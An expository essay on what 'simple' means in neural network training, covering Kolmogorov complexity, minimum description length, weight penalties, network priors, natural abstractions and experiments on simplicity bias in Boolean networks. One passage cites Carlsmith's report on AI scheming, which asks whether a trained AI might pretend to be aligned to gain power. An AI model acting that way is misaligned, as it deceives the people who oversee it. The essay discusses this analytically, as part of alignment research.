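# Human simplicity, description length and weight penalties: what "simple" means when training neural networks

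## What "simple" can mean, and why the difference matters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. The examples rarely determine which function results, because many functions match all of them but differ on other inputs. The designers usually had one of these functions in mind, the *intended solution*, and the others are mistakes even though they fit every training example.

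One common remedy is a penalty on complexity. Instead of the error E(w) alone, training minimises

E(w) + λ · C(w)

where w stands for the weights, C(w) for some measure of complexity, and λ for the price of complexity in units of error. An added term of this kind is an *auxiliary loss*. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) distinguishes two jobs for a preference of this sort. Classical regularisation gives up some fit to the training data in return for lower complexity. An inductive bias, in the sense used there, breaks the tie among models that all fit the data perfectly.

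How the tie breaks depends on the measure C, as a network with two weights shows. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that in every training example the two inputs are equal and the correct answer is twice their common value. Any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. The weights (2, 0) double the first input and ignore the second, while the weights (1, 1) add the two inputs. If C is the sum of the squared weights, it is 4 for doubling and 2 for adding, so adding counts as simpler. If C is the number of non-zero weights, it is 1 for doubling and 2 for adding, so doubling counts as simpler. If C is the sum of the absolute values, it is 2 for both. On the new input (3, 5), the doubling network outputs 6 and the adding network outputs 8. A person can state either rule in a few words, and the training data doesn't show which one the designers wanted.

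### Four families of measure

*Human description length* is how much a person needs to state, learn or follow a rule, measured in words, errors or time. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, counts syllables: "fifty-two" takes three, "ten to the ten" takes four although it names an eleven-digit number, and 637291037 takes eighteen because one can do little except read out the digits. Such counts depend on what the speaker already has words for. Size alone also doesn't explain what strikes people as natural. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) compares two equally small classes of functions, one of them built from the leading terms x³ − 4x² of a function that depended on the training data, and discusses why that class feels tailored while the other does not.

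The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f in a fixed programming language. For a string, it is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) illustrates this with sequences of 10,000 bits. A one-line loop prints 0001 repeated 2,500 times, while the shortest program for a sequence of coin tosses almost certainly contains the whole sequence.

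Restricting descriptions to programs avoids a paradox that arises with descriptions in English. "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" is itself a description of that number, in nineteen syllables. Programs avoid this contradiction, but the tradeoff is that no algorithm computes K. If one did, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds some large number B. That program needs a fixed set of instructions plus the number B, which takes roughly 2 log B bits to write down. For large B the total is far below B, so the program would describe in fewer than B bits a string whose shortest description is longer than B bits, which is a contradiction.

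*Network description length* is the number of bits needed to specify a function through a network's weights. The direct way to specify the function is to write the weights down in some code. A million weights take 16 million bits at 16 bits each, or 4 million at four bits each. The precision is a choice, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that it affects the trade-off between the model's size and its fit.

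A description length can also be derived from probability. If the weights are drawn at random many times, the frequency with which the network computes f is P(f), the *network prior*, and −log₂ P(f) is a length in bits. Kraft's inequality justifies this conversion. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the codeword lengths l satisfy Σ 2^(−l) ≤ 1, and such a code exists for any lengths that satisfy the inequality. Any probability distribution therefore yields a code that uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p. In Bédard's example, eight horses race, four with chances of winning of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the other four with a chance of 1/64 each. The first four horses get codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, and the others get 6 bits each. Reporting the winner then takes 2 bits on average, compared with 3 if all codewords had the same length.

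*Weight norms* measure the total size of the weights, and *sparsity* means having few non-zero weights or few active units. The textbook chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) gives the L2 norm, which is based on the sum of squared weights, as a common form of penalty. The L1 norm adds up their absolute values. In practice the L2 penalty is often applied as *weight decay*. The slope of λw² is 2λw, so a step of plain gradient descent with step size η shrinks each weight w by a small fraction, multiplying it by (1 − 2ηλ), and subtracts the usual correction for error.

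Weight norms are popular partly because they are convenient. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) says that a useful measure should apply across tasks and architectures, be computable for large trained models, and be at least approximately differentiable, so that training can reduce it. According to the paper, measures based on description length are hard to quantify for networks and rarely yield a practical training objective. A sum of squared weights is trivial to calculate and differentiate, but that doesn't show whether it tracks any other kind of simplicity.

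### Changing the language

Kolmogorov complexity comes with a choice of programming language. The usual reason for not worrying about the choice is the *invariance theorem*: for any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof is to put an interpreter for A, written in B, in front of the shortest program for x in A. This gives a program for x in B that is longer than the original by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. Exchanging the languages gives the bound in the other direction. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, read the constant as the length of a program, in LISP for instance, that interprets the other language.

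Suppose the intended rule takes 300 bits in A, 40 fewer than a rival rule that fits the same data, and a translator between A and B takes 10,000 bits in either direction. The theorem then guarantees only that the intended rule takes at most 10,300 bits in B and the rival at most 10,340. The shortest programs in B could still be 50 bits for the rival and 900 bits for the intended rule, and a learner that picks the shortest program in B would then pick the rival. To guarantee that the intended rule is also shorter in B, its lead in A would have to exceed 20,000 bits, twice the translator's length, because one rule's length may rise by up to 10,000 bits while the other's falls by as much.

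Languages that reverse a given order are easy to construct. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) gives one method, which is to copy an existing language and add one exception, a very short program that outputs the chosen string. *LT²C²* (2013), a paper on a computable "language of thought", makes the general point that every sequence has some machine for which its complexity is minimal. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) adds that c can be arbitrarily large in practice, which greatly affects short strings.

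An obvious objection is that nobody would use such a contrived language. Kolmogorov argued roughly this in 1965, in a passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote. He expected the "reasonable" choices to agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", and concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is practically unique. That seems right for a long novel, but a difference of a few hundred bits is still enough to reverse a 40-bit lead.

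Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the difficulty to whether the languages or the sequence is chosen first. For two fixed languages, the two complexities per symbol converge as the sequence grows. But if the sequence is fixed before the languages are chosen, the difference between its two complexities "can be literally anything". A learner choosing between two given rules is comparing fixed objects, so convergence in the limit doesn't help it.

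### The two-part code

Statisticians get around the uncomputability of K by using narrower codes whose lengths they can calculate. The *minimum description length* principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats learning as compression. In its two-part form the best hypothesis H for the data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number that describe the data with the hypothesis in hand. In Grünwald's example the data are points on a graph and the hypotheses are polynomials. L(H) covers the coefficients, to some precision, and L(D | H) covers the distances between the points and the curve. A polynomial of very high degree passes through every point and leaves nothing to correct, but its coefficients are expensive. A straight line is cheap and leaves large corrections. The sum is lowest somewhere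 in between.

For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to data, L(D | H) is −log P(D | H), which Grünwald considers the only reasonable choice. L(H) has no such default. He grants that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, which puts the procedure "in danger of becoming arbitrary". The danger is greatest in the situation described at the start, where all the candidates fit the data equally well, because L(D | H) is then the same for each and the choice between them depends only on L(H).

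The L2 penalty fits into this formula as the description length of the weights under a particular code, up to a constant. Suppose each weight is written to a fixed precision, using the code suited to a bell curve of variance σ² centred on zero. An outcome of probability p has a code length of −log p, so a weight w has a code length equal to a constant plus an amount proportional to w²/2σ². Adding these lengths over all the weights gives an L2 penalty plus a constant. In the two-weight network, this code gives (1, 1) a shorter description than (2, 0), whereas a code that lists only the non-zero weights and their positions would normally give (1, 1) a longer one.

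Grünwald answers the charge of arbitrariness with a later version of the principle, *refined MDL*. It assigns a code to a whole family of hypotheses 𝓗 instead of to single ones, and scores the family by L(D | Ĥ) + COMP(𝓗). Here Ĥ is the member that fits the data best, and COMP(𝓗) is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable hypotheses in the family. This score accounts for differences in flexibility that counting parameters misses. For example, two laws of psychophysics, Stevens' y = ax^b and Fechner's y = a ln(x + b), have two free parameters each. Yet when Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law, Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of them. Stevens' law is more flexible, and refined MDL penalizes it more.

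However, the repair does not break the tie between solutions within a single network. All weight settings of one architecture belong to the same family, so COMP(𝓗) is the same for all of them and cannot distinguish an intended solution from a rival.

Yang and colleagues also avoid encoding the weights, but they do it with a *prequential* code. The sender trains the network on the first batch of examples, uses it to encode the labels of the next batch, trains again on both batches, and so on. A receiver who knows the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure can repeat every step and end up with the same network without being sent its weights. The total length of the encoded labels, minus the length they would have had under the final network, measures the network's complexity. On two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this measure correlated with the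 gap between training and test performance at 0.9 or more. That is a strong result for prediction on data of the same kind, but the lengths still depend on the choice of code, which here means the shared architecture, starting weights and training procedure.

### "Simple" as "probable beforehand"

Writers on AI safety often conflate these meanings. Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three of them in *Scheming AIs*, his 2023 report on whether a trained AI might pretend to be aligned to gain power.

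*Re-writing simplicity*, which Carlsmith finds in the work of the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, is measured by the length of the code needed to write out the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. It is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity and, like it, depends on the choice of language. People often dismiss that dependence as a mere constant, but Carlsmith says he does not know when such constants matter.

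*Parameter simplicity* is roughly the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm, so it is a form of network description length. Carlsmith admits that the notion is hazy and leaves open how to measure it. He uses it anyway because a network has a limited number of parameters, and an algorithm that takes up fewer of them leaves more free to improve performance elsewhere. He finds this the most convincing reason to expect training to select for simplicity. The argument applies to re-writing simplicity only to the extent that the two kinds of simplicity are correlated.

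Another sense is *trivial simplicity*, where "simple" just means "probable beforehand". If each of a thousand people in a town is equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" has a prior probability of about a half and needs one bit of evidence. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" needs more bits, so one could call it less simple. Occam's razor is the claim that hypotheses that are simple by some independent standard are more probable. If "simple" means "probable", the razor is true by definition and has no content.

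If the network prior is used to measure a function's length, as −log₂ P(f), then the functions that random weights compute often are short by definition. Finding that networks with random weights favour short functions is informative only if shortness is measured independently, for instance by how well a compression program shrinks the function's table of outputs. Carlsmith suspects a similar problem with the Levin bound, a theoretical result that P(f) is at most 2^(−K(f) + O(1)). As he understands it from one summary, the bound would hold for any distribution over parameters and so reveals little about any particular one. He says that he has not looked into it closely and that others consider it non-trivial. Experiments that use practical compression measures seem to him more substantive.

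Sterkenburg makes the point more generally. He discusses Ray Solomonoff's theoretical method of prediction, which mixes the predictions of all programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Its advocates take it as a foundation for Occam's razor. But probabilities can be converted into code lengths as well as the reverse, so any predictor can be said to favour short descriptions. If a predictor assigns probability μ(x) to a sequence x, then −log μ(x) is the length of a description of x, and the predictor favours sequences for which this length is small. For example, a predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to one arbitrary thousand-digit string has a one-bit description of that string. Every predictor therefore has a simplicity bias of some kind, and reporting that a network has such a bias conveys very little unless the code is specified.

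Carlsmith uses "simplicity realism" for the view that the reasonable codes all track a single underlying simplicity. He doesn't assume this view, though he has the impression that different measures do often agree, which could have many explanations. Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for one universal machine as the most natural, but thinks they "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". That seems right, so the case for a code has to come from the problems on which people use it.

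### An argument with "simple" in it twice

All this bears on a hopeful line of reasoning about training. A *natural abstraction* is a summary of part of the world that many different learners would arrive at, because it carries the information that is relevant elsewhere. (John Wentworth and David Lorell have a formal version, the natural latent.) If people and networks both arrive at such summaries, a penalty on complexity might steer a network towards what its designers meant:

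1. Intended behaviour rests on natural abstractions.
2. Natural abstractions are simple.
3. Training penalties favour simple solutions.
4. Therefore training penalties favour intended behaviour.

The conclusion follows only if "simple" has the same meaning in premises 2 and 3. Which claim needs proof depends on the meaning chosen.

| Meaning of "simple" | Premise 2 | Premise 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short for a person to state or learn | Plausible, since people are among the learners who arrive at these summaries | Doubtful: a weight penalty makes no reference to people |
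| Low Kolmogorov complexity | Depends on the language | Needs evidence: no algorithm computes K, so a penalty can at best approximate it |
| Cheap for the network to encode | Open, and may vary with the architecture | Plausible where the penalty charges for bits or parameters |
| Few or small weights | Open | True by construction for a weight penalty |
| Probable beforehand | The very thing in need of proof | True by definition of the prior, before any penalty |

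Premise 2 is easiest to believe if "simple" means simple for a human to describe, and premise 3 if it means having a small weight norm. But the conclusion doesn't follow if "simple" changes meaning between the premises. One could fix this by adding a premise that ranking the solutions in question by human description length gives the same order as ranking them by weight norm. That is an empirical claim, which may be true for some tasks and architectures but not others.

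Even if "simple" means the same thing throughout, the premises are too weak. A penalty compares solutions, so the intended solution has to be simpler than every rival that fits the data, not merely simple. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that returns the shortest rule consistent with its examples, in any chosen description language. If the true rule is k bits long, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's error rate on new inputs of the same kind is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n after n examples. For a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, this bound is about 0.7%.

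The guarantee holds whether or not the learner has found the true rule. It can hold for two description languages that select different rules, which then give different outputs on new kinds of input. One of the paper's examples is a language model that solves a problem in steps and can see all its earlier work. If an intermediate result happens to equal the final answer throughout training, the model can learn to copy that result. If copying is the shorter rule, a preference for short rules selects it, and the model fails when the two values differ.

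## What natural-abstraction arguments claim

A computer model of a forest that tracks every molecule would contain everything there is to know about the trees, but none of its variables would stand for "tree". To count the trees, someone would first have to work out which collections of molecules were trees. In some neural networks trained on images, by contrast, a single neuron, or one direction in the joint activity of a few neurons, responds to trees. The alignment researcher John Wentworth draws this contrast in *Alignment By Default* (2020), a forum essay on whether AI systems might end up pursuing human values without any special technique.

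Wentworth explains the difference by limited capacity. Most facts about a tree, such as the positions of its molecules or the pattern of its bark, have no predictable effect on anything far away, because noise from everything in between drowns them out. The molecular model passes all these facts along anyway, but a real network can't, so it has to use a summary, and the most useful summary keeps whatever still matters at a distance. What survives the noise depends mainly on the world and not on the learner, so different learners should arrive at roughly the same summaries. He calls such a summary a natural abstraction if it covers what is relevant to anything far away and doesn't change much with the exact meaning of "far away".

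The essay describes networks as having a "simple embedding" of trees, meaning that it takes little information to point to the part of the trained network that represents trees. A network with a billion weights can have a one-neuron embedding of "tree". The size of the pointer therefore doesn't show how many bits or how much weight the network needed to compute that neuron's activity, which is what a penalty during training would be based on.

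### Existence, convergence and human values

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's 2021 introduction to his research project, divides the hypothesis into three claims: abstractability (a small summary of a system holds the information that is relevant far away from it), human-compatibility (people use these summaries in everyday thought) and convergence (many kinds of learner find approximately the same summaries). For AI alignment, the important questions are whether such abstractions exist, whether networks learn them, and whether human values are among them, and one can answer yes to an earlier question and no to a later one.

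The least controversial claim is that such summaries exist. Predicting how far a sled will slide requires its speed and a few other numbers, but not the state of each atom. The mathematics gives this claim less support than such examples do. Wentworth once called the claim about small summaries basically proven, but later conceded that he had been overexcited, because his theorems did not establish how small the summaries are.

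There is also evidence that networks and people learn similar abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that children learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it. They also cite the success of merging separately trained networks, and work by Huh and colleagues (2024) suggesting that modern networks converge on common internal representations. But those networks learn largely from photographs and text made by people, which could explain part of the agreement.

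A commenter under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives a good counterexample from human cultures. Traditional Polynesian navigators track the position of a reference island, sometimes an imaginary one, relative to the stars. Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding the method, and some took the reference island for an emergency stop. The navigators had as much trouble with bird's-eye maps, although both groups were predicting the same ocean. Another commenter, John Maxwell, proposes separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that the world offers a manageable number of good abstractions and human ones are among them, from a "unique" one, that there is one right set. Wentworth replies that learners need not all use the same abstractions, since islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow. He claims only that natural abstractions are roughly discrete,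 so no two are almost the same. A few examples of snow are then enough to show which concept somebody means.

The useful version seems much better supported, but it gives less reason to use a penalty, because a network with several good abstractions could still base its output on the wrong one.

The claim about human values is the most doubtful. Wentworth expects "human" to be a natural abstraction and human values to be a component of it, much as a branching pattern is a component of "tree". One objection is that values are an accidental collection of drives left over from evolution. Wentworth answers that trees are accidental products of biology too, yet "tree" is a natural abstraction. In *Alignment By Default* he gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict will end up with a simple embedding of human values.

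Having the embedding doesn't make a system act on it. In the essay's scenario, developers next train a second learner on data about what people want, which are only a proxy for human values, and give it access to the first. The data must be good enough for the second learner to benefit from using the first's existing model of human values, but too noisy for it to learn that modelling the data-collection process would score better. Wentworth says that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions. He puts the chance of success at 10–20% if the embedding is there, about 10% for the whole path, and perhaps half that in the long run. The figures are consistent (70% of 10–20% is 7–14%), but they are one person's judgement.

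He later said that the essay had poorly explained the difference between human values and the things humans care about. He endorses the claim that the *things humans care about* are natural abstractions, and he raised his estimate for this together with the general hypothesis to at least 85%. He is agnostic about whether "human values" is itself a natural abstraction, mainly because values differ so much across distant cultures. "Forest" and "pain" may both be natural concepts, but how much a person values preserving a forest relative to relieving pain depends on upbringing and temperament. This distinction makes it easier to believe that intended behaviour rests on natural abstractions, but it also makes that premise less useful. Even if the concepts in the intended solution are natural, the designers' way of combining them still has to be specified, and the hypothesis doesn't imply that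 this takes few bits.

### The natural-latents theorem

Wentworth and Lorell replace relevance at a distance with exact conditions. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe there. Each explains the observations with a *latent variable*, a quantity in the agent's model that is not directly observed. Alice's latent is Λ_A and Bob's is Λ_B. The two latents can be completely different, because models with different internal structures can make identical predictions. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

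Both latents have to satisfy *mediation*, which means that the latent accounts for all the dependence between the two parts:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

For someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂. The other condition is *redundancy*, which means that each part alone is enough to work out the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and two well-separated chunks are approximately independent once the temperature is known.

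By the theorem, Alice has her guarantee if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent. To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose Bob's latent takes a particular value. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But by redundancy these two quantities are always equal. Two quantities can be independent and always equal only if they are constant, so the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

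The converse holds because Bob can choose either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. X₁ is allowed because, once it is known, it gives no further information about X₂, and the same reasoning applies to X₂ with the roles swapped. For Alice's latent to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but not the reverse, because Bob's may contain far more information. If both are natural latents, each determines the other. The theorem proves that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it or compute it efficiently.

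Real cases satisfy the conditions only roughly, so the theorem has an approximate version. Write H(Λ | X) for the average number of bits a person who knows X still needs in order to specify Λ. Let ε_red be the largest such remainder when one tries to work out Alice's latent from a single part, and let ε_med be the dependence, in bits, that Bob's latent leaves between the parts. Then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

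Small violations therefore produce a translation with small errors. Without this, the theorem would apply to almost nothing outside mathematics.

### Checking the conditions on a coin

Suppose that half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Somebody draws one coin and flips it 2,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 1,000 flips, X₂ the second 1,000, and Λ the kind of coin. The batches are strongly dependent, because mostly heads in the first predicts mostly heads in the second. But once you know the kind of coin, the first batch doesn't help predict the second, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds almost exactly, since the majority in either batch reveals the kind of coin with a negligible chance of error. If X₁ and X₂ were single flips instead, each would leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, and redundancy would fail badly. In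 a similar example with a die, Wentworth and Lorell treat 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500, because the error bound they prove gets worse as the number of separate observables grows.

Their own example is harder, because the bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The exact bias still mediates, but each batch of 1,000 flips reveals it only to within about 0.03. The median of a batch is the face that came up more often. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

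The median is not a natural latent, though, because it fails mediation. If the first batch has 950 heads, the second will probably have close to 950 too, but the median records only that heads were in the majority. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and around 2.9 of these remain when the median is known. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth leaves less dependence than the median does, but the rounded value is harder to determine from one batch when the bias lies near a boundary. When the possible biases form a continuum, one finds a compromise between the two conditions.

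The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and critics of the programme have shown that the result depends heavily on this. Suppose two particles are either both near +1 or both near −1, with a little independent noise in each position. Either position is enough to tell which side the particles are on, so the side is a natural latent. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its average position and the distance between the particles. The average still reveals the side, but the distance carries no information about it, so the two variables no longer share that bit. Wentworth replies that some divisions are much more reasonable than others because physical interactions are local. This is plausible for trees and gases, but changing the variables can still change which latents count as natural, much as changing the programming language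 can change Kolmogorov complexity.

### From natural latents to short codes and small weights

Both conditions concern only which variables carry information about which others, not the length of a program or the size of a weight. Two variables can therefore satisfy them equally well and still differ in description length. If we measure the temperature of a gas on a scale of 1,000 levels and shuffle the labels at random, the shuffled temperature satisfies mediation and redundancy exactly as well as the original, because each determines the other. The two variables are equivalent by the theorem's standard, but for almost any shuffle, a program that computes the new one has to contain the table of labels, which takes log₂(1000!) or about 8,500 bits.

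To draw conclusions about training penalties from natural latents, we therefore also need to assume that, among the solutions that fit the data, those that use the natural latent need fewer bits or smaller weights than those that don't.

There is a decent case for this. Since every mediator determines the natural latent, no mediator can have lower entropy than the natural latent. In the bag of coins, Bob could predict the second batch by storing the whole first batch, which would take about 470 bits with the best possible code. Storing only the kind of coin would let him predict equally well with one bit. For this reason, Wentworth and Lorell say one should "intuitively expect" predictors with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents. A penalty on the information that passes from one part of a network to another would also favor representing them.

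Even an L2 penalty can favor a shared summary. Suppose 50 outputs of a linear network with one hidden layer must each equal the sum of the same 100 inputs. If each output has its own hidden unit to compute the sum, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 1,000. If one hidden unit computes the sum and passes it to all 50 outputs, the minimum is about 141. Many outputs can share a natural latent in the same way because it is relevant to many distant things.

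*Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski's account of work by Sam Eisenstat, connects shared concepts to code length more directly. It describes an information desk whose clerks answer questions from a library of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of a visitor's questions. The library's score is the total amount of text fetched, and lower is better. Because visitors may ask several questions at once, putting differential equations in one notebook, tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, gives a better score than repeating them in two. Eisenstat proved that any two approximately efficient libraries contain approximately equivalent latent variables. So minimising at least one kind of description length makes different learners agree.

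However, that quantity measures the effort of retrieval, which Demski contrasts with total length, the quantity that Kolmogorov complexity and ordinary compression measure. He points out that the shortest program for some data, which people tend to picture as a beautiful scientific theory, can equally be "an incomprehensible mess", because total length doesn't reward being able to use one part without unpacking the rest. A penalty on the total bits in a network's weights doesn't reward this either.

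A second problem is that entropy measures a variable's values, while a weight penalty applies to the computation that produces them. Whether a photograph shows a tree is at most one bit, but computing it from the pixels takes a long program. If every tree in the training photographs is green and nothing else is, "contains green pixels" is also at most one bit, and it takes a very short program. The bandwidth argument doesn't distinguish between the two, but a penalty on program length favors the green pixels. The L2 reduction in the linear network has a similar weakness. It comes from sharing, so a mistaken summary would reduce the penalty just as much if all 50 outputs shared it.

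In a comment under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Maxwell writes the training objective as reconstruction error plus "other stuff", a term meant to make the learned representation useful. Conditional independence is one candidate for that term, and the conventional choice is a measure of complexity, such as the number of dimensions. He guesses that training for independence alone would not discourage a learner from using 100 nearly redundant dimensions where one would do.

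A training objective could thus include a penalty on complexity without a condition for naturalness, or the reverse. The link between naturalness and program length remains a research question, and the project page *Convergence of abstractions* lists an algorithmic theory of abstractions among its group's research directions. For weight norms, the linear network shows that the link can hold, but whether it does in a given case depends on the weight norms that the rival solutions need in the same architecture.

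## Boolean rules: what networks and people find simple

A *Boolean function* gives a yes or no answer for every combination of its yes/no inputs. With n inputs there are 2^n combinations, so a table of 2^n ones and zeros fully describes the function. Seven inputs give a table of 128 entries and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. Boolean functions make the different kinds of simplicity unusually easy to compare, because researchers can ask a person to learn the rule behind a table, run a compression program on the same table, and train a network to reproduce it.

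### Counting what random weights compute

Written as a formula, the network prior, or the share of random weight settings that compute f, is

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(w) = f] p(w) dw

where p(w) is the distribution of the weights, N(w) is the function that the network computes with weights w, and the bracket equals 1 if that function is f and 0 otherwise. Nobody can solve this integral for a deep network, but it is easy to estimate by sampling. One draws a set of weights, runs all 128 inputs through the network and writes down the resulting table. After many draws, the share that produced f's table is an estimate of P(f).

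Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, drew random weights 10^8 times for networks with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units. The weights came from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width σw they could vary. As a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, they used a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the new patterns that appear in the truth table from left to right.

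The width matters because the units in most of these networks apply the S-shaped function tanh. Large weights put such a network in a *chaotic* regime, where a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer, so similar inputs get unrelated answers. Small weights put it in an *ordered* regime, where such differences shrink. The probability of a function fell steeply as its complexity rose at σw = 1, but much less steeply at σw = 8. Researchers had already found that random networks favour simple functions, but they couldn't change the strength of this bias much, so they couldn't rule out that something else made the networks generalise well.

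The strength of the bias matters because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. The σw = 1 network came close to this. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the total for each level grows as 2^(0.1K), so functions of complexity 120 are collectively about a thousand times more likely than functions of complexity 20. The researchers estimated that at σw = 8 the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but even this was not enough to offset the growth in the number of functions.

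The researchers then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 cases and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test. When the target function was simple, the σw = 1 network made far fewer errors than the σw = 8 network. When the target was very complex, both did badly. Over 1,000 training runs per target, the function that the σw = 1 network reached most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σw = 8 network usually reached a function more complex than the target. A stronger bias toward simplicity therefore helps if the intended function is simple, and otherwise tends to produce a simpler function that fits the training cases but is wrong elsewhere.

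### From the prior to trained networks

Sampling weights is not how anyone trains a network, so the prior is only of interest if it predicts what training does. Bayes' rule gives the prediction. If S is the training set, then

P(f | S) = P(S | f) · P(f) / P(S).

P(S | f) is 1 if f fits every training example and 0 if it doesn't. Its average over all training sets of size m is about (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the share of all cases that f gets wrong. For m = 64, a function that is wrong in one case out of 128 fits about 61% of training sets, and one that is wrong in 10% of cases fits about 0.1%.

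There are too many functions to do this one by one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. For each level K, they took the five most accurate functions they could find, averaged (1 − ε)^m over them, and multiplied the average by the prior probability of that level. They compared the results with the complexity of the functions that networks learned through *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual training method, which adjusts the weights step by step using small batches of examples. The calculation reproduced the main trends for three targets, several training set sizes and both values of σw, and it changed little when they averaged over one or fifty functions instead of five.

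The calculation is impressive for one so crude, but it predicts only how complex the learned function will be, not which function the network will learn. It also assumes, without proof, that the average over five functions scales in the same way as the true sum over the whole group. For networks trained on images, the researchers could check only the general pattern. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, errors on new images rose with σw, and random networks had more intricate boundaries between classes at σw = 2 than at σw = 1.

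An appendix to the 2023 preprint of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reviews evidence on whether the preference for simple functions comes from the network or from SGD. An earlier comparison on images and film reviews found that SGD reaches a given function about as often as random sampling does when only samples that fit the training data are kept. But many studies credit SGD itself. In linear models, for example, SGD provably converges to the boundary that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Training on small batches can improve accuracy by up to 5%, which matters in practice but is small next to the gap between a working network and a random guess. The appendix also cites a 2016 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which networks generalised well without weight decay or other explicit penalties.

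Much of the preference for simple functions therefore exists before anyone adds a penalty. The tanh networks give some reason to think a penalty on weights could strengthen it, since smaller random weights went with simpler functions. But when the researchers used ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, σw made almost no difference. The reason is easy to see in a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), where multiplying all the weights by 8 makes the sum of their squares 64 times larger but leaves every yes/no answer the same.

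### A short program can still be improbable

The theoretical background to these results is the *coding theorem*, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974. It concerns a universal computer that runs random bits as its program. The probability that this computer prints x is

P(x) = 2^(−K(x) + O(1)),

where O(1) stands for a term that doesn't grow with x. Simple outputs are probable and complex ones are improbable. The first half is easy to prove. The shortest program for x has K(x) bits, and the random bits begin with exactly this program with probability 2^(−K(x)), so P(x) can't be smaller than that.

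This half of the proof doesn't carry over to networks, because a short program for f is not a setting of the weights. The other half does. Since the network prior gives f a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits, a program can print f's table if it contains that codeword and a description of the network and the sampling procedure. If that description takes c bits, K(f) is at most about −log₂ P(f) + c, which gives

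P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

This is only an upper bound. A complex function has to be improbable, but a simple function can have any probability at all.

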